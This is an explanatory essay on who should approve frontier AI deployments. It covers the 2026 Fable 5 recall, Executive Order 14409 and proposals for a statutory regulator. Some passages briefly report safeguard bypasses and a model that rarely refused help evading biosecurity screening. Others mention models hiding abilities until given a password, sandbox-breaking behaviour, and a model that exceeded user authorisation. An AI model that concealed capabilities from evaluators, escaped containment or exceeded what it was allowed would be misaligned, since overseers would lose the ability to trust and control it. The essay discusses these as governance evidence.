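# Choosing the body that approves frontier AI deployments: a single regulator, process-based review or external audit

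## What it means to approve a deployment, and the two ways to get it wrong

Approving a deployment means deciding whether a finished AI model may go into use, may go into use with limits, or has to wait. The decision is hardest for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time, because nobody has yet seen what such a model does when millions of people use it. Developers have mostly made the decision themselves. There are three main proposals for giving somebody else a say. Under a single regulator, one public agency decides on each model the law covers. Under process-based review, a reviewer approves the developer's safety procedures and governance, and the developer then releases models without separate approval for each. Under external audit, an organisation outside both the developer and the government carries out the assessment.

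Researchers and lawmakers do not agree on where the frontier starts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Under this definition, somebody must estimate the danger before knowing whether the rules apply, and some of the co-authors preferred to go by how new and broad the capabilities are. California's transparency law of September 2025, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer can work that out before training starts, but computing power is a rough guide to capability because better data and algorithms can partly substitute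 for it.

### What counts as deployment

The most familiar kind of deployment is public release through a website or a programming interface. A developer can also start with selected partners. OpenAI agreed to do this in mid-2026 with its GPT-5.6 models, which went first to a group of government-approved partners, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). In both cases the model stays on servers the developer controls, so the developer can add filters, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 after a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access, and restored Fable 5 some weeks later.

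Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall them. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms. They advise developers to keep the legal and technical means to roll a model back at short notice, and so not to publish weights until doing so looks sufficiently safe. They add that a hosted model can also become hard to withdraw, if customers use it where a sudden shutdown would itself be dangerous.

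A company can also deploy a system internally, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making it available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. This is in some respects the least guarded form of deployment, although it sounds like the mildest. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal model may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs. A public release brings user reports, press coverage and the attention of rivals, but outsiders don't see internal use, and a regulator learns about it mainly from what the company chooses to disclose.

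The law treats internal use inconsistently. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use, but it also requires large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that nobody has defined "extensively". The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, would allow enforcement only once a system leaves the company.

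Deployment has to include internal use if approval is to mean much. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all seem to have been used internally before their public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). A body that rules only on public release would have reviewed each of them late. The companies have started to move their own checks earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in September 2026 that the industry's older safety frameworks (a developer's written plans for finding and limiting severe risks from its models) had dealt mainly with the deployment of finished models. He said OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, before major reinforcement-learning runs, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Anthropic now waits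 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). It is therefore less clear than it seems when a model is "finished".

### Four jobs inside one approval

An approval looks like a single act. It contains four jobs, and different bodies can hold them.

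Somebody has to set the standard, which means saying in advance what results lead to what outcome. Anderljung and colleagues sketched one with four outcomes:

- A model that is incredibly unlikely to pose severe risks, such as a chatbot with school-level biology, ships with no extra restrictions.
- A model with no discovered severe risk but real uncertainty, such as an assistant that reads the scientific literature as well as a person does, ships with close monitoring and limits on who may receive the weights. After perhaps 12 quiet months it could move up to the first class.
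- A model that can help design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, ships only with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users.
- A model that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture does not ship, and the developer considers deleting it.

Somebody has to gather evidence about which class a model belongs in, decide on the class, and recall the model (suspend or restrict it after deployment) if that decision turns out to be wrong. The three designs divide these tasks roughly as follows, though actual proposals vary.

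| Job | Single regulator | Process-based review | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The agency, within its statute | The reviewer says what a safety framework must contain; the developer writes it | Government or a standards body |
| Gathering the evidence | The developer and the agency's own testers | The developer tests the models; the reviewer inspects the procedures | The auditor, with access from the developer |
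| Deciding | The agency, model by model | The developer, while its procedures remain approved | The auditor, if release legally depends on its certificate; otherwise the developer |
| Recalling | The agency | The developer; the reviewer can suspend its approval | The auditor withdraws the certificate; government enforces |

The third row matters most. An approving body is one whose refusal stops a deployment, so an auditor who can only publish a critical report does not qualify. SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but it does not let any official veto a release. Proposals also combine features from different columns. The legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined in November 2026 would combine independent audits with a government power to block releases.

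### The two errors, and the cost of waiting

The approving body can make two kinds of error. A false positive is holding back a model that is safe enough to deploy, and a false negative is approving one that is too dangerous. "Positive" means that the body judged the model dangerous, just as a positive medical test means that a disease was detected.

| | The model is safe enough to deploy | The model is too dangerous to deploy |
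|---|---|---|
| **The body holds it back** | False positive: people go without a useful model | Correct refusal |
| **The body lets it through** | Correct approval | False negative: the model does harm that a refusal would have prevented |

Writing on drug approval often uses "false positive" and "false negative" the other way round. A drug trial tests whether a drug works, so a "positive" is a drug that seems to work, and a false positive is a useless drug that gets onto the market. The closest equivalent in AI deployment is a false negative. An argument that the drug regulator is too strict may therefore say that it tolerates too few false positives, but the same argument about an AI regulator would say that it tolerates too few false negatives.

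Whether a model is "safe enough" also depends on how it is deployed. The vaccine-designing assistant may be safe enough behind identity checks but too dangerous as a free download. In that case, a flat refusal is a false positive, unrestricted release is a false negative, and the right answer is to release it with limits. The judgment also needs a baseline. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what people could already pose without it.

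Wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct than wrongly approving one. A withheld model can be released a month later. A hosted model can be withdrawn, though this doesn't undo any harm it has already done, and published weights can't be recalled. But wrongful approvals are probably easier to notice. A dangerous model in wide use may cause a widely reported incident, whereas a withheld model has no record of public use to show that it was safe. A body that learns only from its visible mistakes would therefore tend to become more cautious.

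When the evidence doesn't fully separate safe models from dangerous ones, reducing one error increases the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer combines its evidence into one danger score, and that safe models score from 0 to 60 and dangerous ones from 40 to 100. If the reviewer stops every model above 60, every safe model ships, but so does every dangerous model that scored between 40 and 60. If it lowers the threshold to 40, it stops every dangerous model but also holds back the safe models between 40 and 60. Any threshold in between lets some dangerous models through and holds back some safe ones. A better test could reduce both errors by shrinking the overlap to, say, 48 to 52, but better evidence usually takes time. A safe model held for ninety days of review is a false positive for those ninety days. Even short delays matter to developers. When Anthropic put off training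 its next generation of models in November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Waiting also carries risks, since thieves can steal a model before its release and staff may already be using it.

### From licences to a quarrel over the referee

The current idea of requiring approval to deploy frontier models took shape in July 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues published a white paper that ranked ways of enforcing safety standards by severity. The mildest was voluntary certification, which they thought was likely to be insufficient. Next came a supervisory authority that could investigate and fine. The strictest was a licence, which requires a check before any harm occurs rather than after. A developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely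 and would keep it by showing compliance with set safety standards, much as a drug company cannot sell a drug without proper testing. They also considered a second licence, for development, because models can be stolen or used internally, and some are never meant for release. Their precedents were experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens, which must register and accept inspections.

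The paper considered licensing suitable only for the highest-risk activities and possibly too burdensome for the models of 2023, a more cautious position than its reputation as a call for licensing might suggest. Its co-authors included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and in a short summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called suspicion about this "healthy". The worry is capture, in which a reviewer comes to serve the interests of those it reviews or of the politicians above it.

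Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also backed licensing, in a bipartisan framework they put forward the same year. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, described what a fuller system might look like, with separate licences for the data centre, the training run and the deployment. Microsoft would apply for a licence for the facility, and OpenAI would apply first to train a model there and then to release it. Smith found no federal body clearly suited to running the system. The Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency were all possible, and whichever was chosen would need speed perhaps more than anything else.

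By the summer of 2026 the heads of the three leading companies were asking for something of the kind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the plans that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published within five weeks of one another. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and a body that could limit access to the most dangerous ones. They disagreed about what kind of body this should be. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the first day to block a release. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, beginning with voluntary reviews.

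In the *Financial Times* of 1 July 2026, Altman proposed an international forum under American leadership that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Axios described it as a certifying body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with access to models and markets as leverage. That leverage applies to whole companies and countries, and it is less clear how it would stop a single model from being deployed on a given day. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant, as SiliconANGLE observed, but outsiders can see very little of a training run inside a data centre. Altman's idea had also come up at a G7 summit, where the companies offered to help set common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*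 (2026) urged governments to accept on condition that they and civil society had a part in the process and that the results were enforceable.

Not everyone in the industry agrees. In September 2026 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that competition and liability already give each company enough reason to be careful, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang wanted existing liability law tried first, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", a set of fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and small ones cannot. The objection has some force, because the companies asking for an approval requirement are the ones best equipped to meet it. It applies less to a rule that covers only the few most capable models, which all three chief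 executives had said they wanted.

Congress had settled none of this by early December. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace, there was a voluntary accord at the White House but no new law. The federal government had nonetheless restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice that summer, in what Axios called "improvised regulation".

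## Approval at the White House's discretion since June 2026

Both interventions go back to a model that Anthropic had decided not to offer to the public. In early April 2026, the company began giving selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. Accounts sometimes confuse this model with Mythos 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) dates Mythos 5 to April, but it came out in June as an update to Mythos Preview, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*.

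The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, could already examine unreleased models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). But CAISI has no authority to restrict a model.

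### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each new model. Trump called off the first signing, saying he did not want to slow innovation, and David Sacks dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days, according to media reports cited by the Brennan Center.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to set up a review process. They had to design classified tests of hacking ability and, with developers, a voluntary framework. The NSA's director would decide which models scored high enough on the tests to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could use the framework to ask whether a model was covered, to give the government access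 to it for up to 30 days, and to choose with officials which "trusted partners" would get it early. Under a final clause, nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

The order's 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", although press reports generally said they come before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor says when anyone else may have the model, so a developer and the government could agree to restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would escape review under the order.

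### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and used classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation) to block risky requests about hacking. Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available to a small group of organisations that defend networks and infrastructure.

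Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

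Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Amodei refused, saying that the flaws were limited and that no developer can make a model immune to such tricks. *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, in the Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, relayed this account from Politico. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official described the controls to Politico as a last resort, used only after officials had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate.

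Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then negotiated with Anthropic by phone, and the company sent researchers to the Commerce Department to work on a fix. On June 26 the government restored Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. The controls lasted 18 days and users waited one more, so some accounts give 18 days and others 19.

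By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Lutnick's letter also recorded Anthropic's promises to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

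OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while the Fable controls were in force. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Axios' source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

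Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it was doing so at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reason for complying, which was that this looked like the quickest route to a broad release. According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), the administration gave its approval on July 8 and OpenAI set the general launch for July 9, after a 13-day wait for the public.

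Officials made these decisions before the order's framework existed. The Commerce Department led both, although the order gives it only a consulting role, through its standards institute.

| Body | Role under the order | Known part in events |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Its director decides which models are covered; helps design the framework | Any designations are secret |
| Treasury and CISA | Design the framework with the NSA | Framework finished by early August |
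| Commerce Department | Consulted through its standards institute | Imposed and lifted the Fable controls; sought assurances about GPT-5.6 |
| CAISI (within that institute) | Not named | Tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards |
| White House | The national cyber director and science adviser are consulted | Joined the Fable talks; keeps the framework confidential |

### A finished framework that the public cannot read

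The framework was finished by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House confirmed this on August 3 but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. Officials met the companies on August 4. Only the participating firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would learn the details, according to an account carried by the AI Now Institute.

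The first model known to have gone through the new process was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company had rated as critical for cyber capability. Altman said in early September that the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", and called it productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. A week later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review or disclose that one took place. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it, starting with which models it covers.

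It is therefore unclear whether the government reviewed all of the autumn's models. OpenAI itself held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November after outside tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. By early December, no public record had established whether American officials cleared either release, attached conditions or took no part.

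*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, one of OpenAI's private testers, says that SecureBio received the model on October 26 and completed its final report on November 13. It also says that, with the outer layer of classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests to help evade the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a variant that refused every time. Nobody has published anything similar about a review under Trump's order. Soon after he signed it, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026).

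### Why a government might want to decide this way

A newly discovered weakness in a publicly available model can require a same-day decision. The Commerce Department got Fable 5 offline within hours of sending its letter. An agency that had to give notice, hold a hearing and write up its findings would have taken longer, and if the weakness had been serious, attackers could have exploited it in the meantime.

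The executive branch also has information nobody else has. The NSA may know which foreign groups are trying to misuse a model and which American systems they could break into. Much of this can't go into a public ruling. There is also a decent argument for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them.

Discretion let officials start at once. Altman said in September that he had expected Congress to set basic rules after he testified in 2023, and it still had not. A president who waited for a statute would have had no way to respond to Mythos. Discretion can also be less restrictive than a licensing law, because officials can leave most models alone and drop a restriction as soon as they are satisfied. The public got both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within three weeks.

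The government's explanations were brief. The order refers to working "collaboratively with the private sector" and avoiding burdensome regulation. A Commerce spokesman said the department had worked diligently to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security", according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of talks aimed to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported. Some critics accept part of the government's case. De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

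The argument from speed is strong for emergencies but much weaker for routine review before a launch, where the order allows up to 30 days and officials have time to write down their reasons. Similarly, only the details need to be secret. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption long specified the key lengths that triggered control, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

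### Objections from left and right

The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute agree that a voluntary process backed by the threat of export controls is a licensing system in practice. That makes the administration an approving body, regardless of the order's last clause. Cato opposes all licensing, but it considers this arrangement worse than even the Food and Drug Administration's, because the FDA must decide on technical grounds, under powers that Congress defined.

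Cato and the Atlantic Council both complain that there is no public standard. Cato wrote that after the summer's two cases, nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The Atlantic Council's analysis asks the Commerce Department to publish which capabilities trigger a review, what level of severity separates a fixable bug from an emergency, and how much notice a company will get. De Mooy raises the same problem about the trusted partners. About 100 organisations had early access by August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

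A developer that thinks the decision is wrong has no set way to contest it. Anthropic got its models back through private negotiation. The order also lacks a default rule, so it is unclear what happens if 30 days pass without a decision. Formally, the developer could then release the model, but the Brennan Center observes that it would be risking legal and financial retaliation. De Mooy proposes that the model ship by default unless the government names a legal power to hold it longer. For emergency orders, the Atlantic Council proposes a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, notice to congressional committees within 48 hours, and expiry after 30 days unless the government renews the order with new evidence. An expiry date would have limited how long the Commerce Department could use the ban as leverage, though it would not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner.

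The charge of unequal treatment is harder to judge. Anthropic had been in dispute with the administration since February, when it refused to drop contract limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation while an appeals court upheld another. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could hold back one company's model while approving that of a rival, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute played any part in the Fable order.

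The two summer cases don't prove favouritism. OpenAI accepted a limited launch before anyone had the model, whereas Anthropic had already launched and, if Politico's sources are right, refused a request to withdraw. The cases also don't support Cato's claim that companies that stay out of the tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic says it worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch, yet it still lost the model for 18 days. That should worry other developers at least as much as the risk of retaliation for staying out.

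The arrangement's legal basis is also weak. Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute, and expects that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme without one. The Fable directive did rest on an existing power, export control. But the Atlantic Council argues that export controls are meant for defined end uses, such as developing a weapon, and are poorly suited to withdrawing a whole commercial service from every foreign national. The arrangement "needs no new law" mainly because companies comply. If one refused and sued, the government would have to show that export law gives it this power.

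### Was the Fable order a mistake?

The directive was a false positive if Fable 5 was safe enough to stay in use. Otherwise, the directive was a correct recall, and the launch three days earlier was a false negative.

Anthropic's evidence suggests a false positive. When its staff repeated the tasks in Amazon's report, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model they tried, including one of Anthropic's small ones, could write the same demonstration code. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. The bypass added very little to what people could already do without the model, which is the baseline Anderljung and colleagues use. Anthropic was testing its own product, but anyone with the report could check the comparison.

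A defender of the directive would say that the ability behind the safeguards matters more than the first results of the bypass. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using that ability. A way around them surfaced within three days of launch, so an official could reasonably worry about the next one, especially since Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Officials may also have had intelligence that they could not share. On the other side, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

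Whether the directive was a false positive depends on the recall rule. If the government had announced that it would recall a model when a bypass gave users hacking abilities that no other public model offers, Anthropic's tests would make the directive a false positive. The recall would be correct if the announced rule had covered any model with Mythos-level abilities once someone got past its safeguards, whatever they obtained. Nobody outside knows whether officials applied one of these rules, another rule or none. Even insiders may not be able to say, because according to Politico's sources both sides agreed during the talks that the government had no clear tools for assessing such incidents.

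Officials might have lifted the controls because the new classifier removed a real danger, or because they had concluded that there was never much danger. Lutnick's public remarks about "alignment" and the promises in his letter fit both explanations. The GPT-5.6 case is also unclear, because the government never published what it was looking for during those 13 days or what it found.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate jailbreaks on how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they require, and how easily others could find them. A government that adopted such a scale could publish a score with every recall, and outsiders could dispute it. But the companies under review would have written the scale, and the Fable bypass would score close to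 zero on the first criterion, based on Anthropic's own tests.

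## The case for a single regulator with power to block a release

Supporters of a single regulator want to keep the power that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5 and put it under a statute. One public agency would decide whether each covered model could be released, using a standard set in advance and evidence the developer had to produce. The usual comparisons are with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Both agencies rely on conditions that AI may not meet.

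### Tests plus a veto

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use the term "approval regulation" for the FDA's method. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before doing something such as selling a product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead with all or part of its plan.

To get a medicine approved, a firm tests the molecule on animals and then on people, in three phases of trials that the agency follows on roughly the same schedule. The firm collects the results in a large dossier, and the agency approves or refuses the drug. After approval, the agency can still order more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

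Many rules include the power to require tests or the power to block a release, but not both. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report certain test results, but it did not tie those results to any approval. An agency that could block a release but not require tests would have to rely on what firms chose to show it.

The combination also leads firms to test more and to use the methods the agency trusts, because an agency usually demands more proof than a firm would demand of itself. Firms also have a reason to maintain a good reputation with the agency, since they can then expect a better chance of approval and a shorter wait for their next product. This matters to drug companies because they earn most from their newest medicines. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether this is the best way to regulate medicines, and they doubt that AI is ready for it.

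### Two gates for one model

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a full approval procedure for AI, based mainly on the FAA's. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would cover any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. The developer would need approval before training and again before deployment.

In the first application, the developer describes the model's design and data, the training timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It also predicts what the model will be able to do at set points during training, and the regulator examines these predictions most closely. The developer has a reason to be accurate, because guessing too low risks a pause when the model exceeds the prediction, and guessing too high means paying for precautions it doesn't need. Salvador wants this early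 check because thieves can steal a model as soon as it is trained.

During training, the agency and the developer list the requirements for deployment and plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. The developer runs the experiments. The agency has full access to the model, repeats an unannounced sample of the experiments, and can add its own. If the agency is satisfied with the results, it issues a document listing the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal. Testing and incident reports continue after release.

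Salvador grades twelve problems with this scheme and calls five of them "deep", meaning that the scheme needs much more work on them before it can succeed:

- **Unapproved deployment.** A developer could secretly use a model in-house, or get one model approved and deploy another. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel cars with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road, and researchers have shown that a model can hide its abilities until it receives a password.
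- **Writing the requirements.** Nobody knows how to list everything that would have to be true of a model for it to be safe.
- **Showing compliance.** Even with a good list, the available tests may not prove that a model meets it.
- **The computing threshold.** A fixed figure goes out of date. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.
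- **Lost speed.** Review could slow American developers enough to cost the country its lead.

Two of these five concern whether anyone can demonstrate safety at all. The FAA has thousands of specific requirements for transport aircraft, but it wrote them over decades of experience with aircraft and their failures. An AI agency would have to start with far fewer requirements.

### The proposals of 2026

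In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that the United States regulate frontier models as the FAA regulates aircraft. Models above a computing threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private organisation authorised by the government. Testing would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if the model posed unacceptable risks in those areas.

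Amodei runs Anthropic, which the agency would regulate. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the proposal (Rozen, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but they are a reason to read its details in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026).

Anthropic's framework is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. The FAA must certify a new type of airliner before the manufacturer can sell it, but the framework doesn't require a similar certificate for a model. The developer publishes a report on a model's abilities and risks when it releases the model, and an independent evaluator reviews the wider risk report that the developer publishes every six months. The agency can step in if a report is missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or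 the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also offers lawmakers several optional limits. One would make the agency go to court for each remedy. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, so it could stop a dangerous model only after the developer or an evaluator had called it dangerous, or because of a fault in the paperwork. That second limit would bring the system closer to external audit than to FDA approval. A legislature could therefore adopt the framework and end up with something much weaker than the approval regulation Amodei's essay seems to call for.

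Even so, it goes further than OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier. The evaluator in that plan cannot block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

The think tank Third Way proposed a more literal version of this idea in August. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) calls for a compulsory review of every frontier model before public release and a ban on releasing any model that fails. Sexton presents two options without choosing between them. One gives the decision to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, and the other uses private auditors licensed by the government.

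| | Salvador | Anthropic | Sexton, CAISI option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Planned training above 10^26 operations | Training above 10^25 operations, by a developer with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Frontier models, defined by training volume and capability |
| When the agency acts | Before training and before deployment | When it finds a violation | Before public release |
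| Who supplies the evidence | The developer; the agency repeats a sample | The developer and an independent evaluator | CAISI, consulting the intelligence agencies |
| After release | The agency can suspend or revoke approval | The agency can restrict use in extreme cases | Testing continues; decisions have time limits and can be reversed |

Congress has considered narrower measures. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. Compulsory access would give the government evidence, but not the power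 to block a release. The states' experience suggests a veto would be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law.

### Why one agency

Supporters' best evidence is the summer of 2026, when at least five federal bodies had some part in reviewing frontier models and none had to explain a decision to the public. If a statute names one agency, Congress knows whom to summon when a model causes harm, and a developer knows whom to sue.

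A statutory agency can also compel developers to comply. Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can leave at any time, and those whose models would fail are the most likely to do so. A private auditor can refuse a certificate, but it needs government enforcement if the developer releases the model anyway.

A public agency could also draw on classified intelligence, as the White House does now. Sexton argues that CAISI could use classified material more easily than a private auditor could, and would fit well alongside the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

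Another argument for a single regulator is equal treatment. Sexton asks whether officials would have issued the same order if the telephone call about Fable 5 had been about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the memo describes as similarly capable. That description is based on a comparison of the two models' coding skills, which is weak evidence about danger. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce the Fable results supports the point better. An agency with a published standard would at least have had to explain why one model failed it and another did not.

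The effect of approval regulation on safety evidence may matter most in the long run. Developers decide how much to spend on safety testing, and a more convincing test now mainly earns them goodwill, but under approval regulation it could get a model to market sooner. Salvador adds that AI developers, like drug companies, would have good reason to stay on good terms with a regulator, because newer models overtake theirs within about a year. A developer that cheated and then faced slower reviews could quickly fall behind.

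### What the agency would be approving

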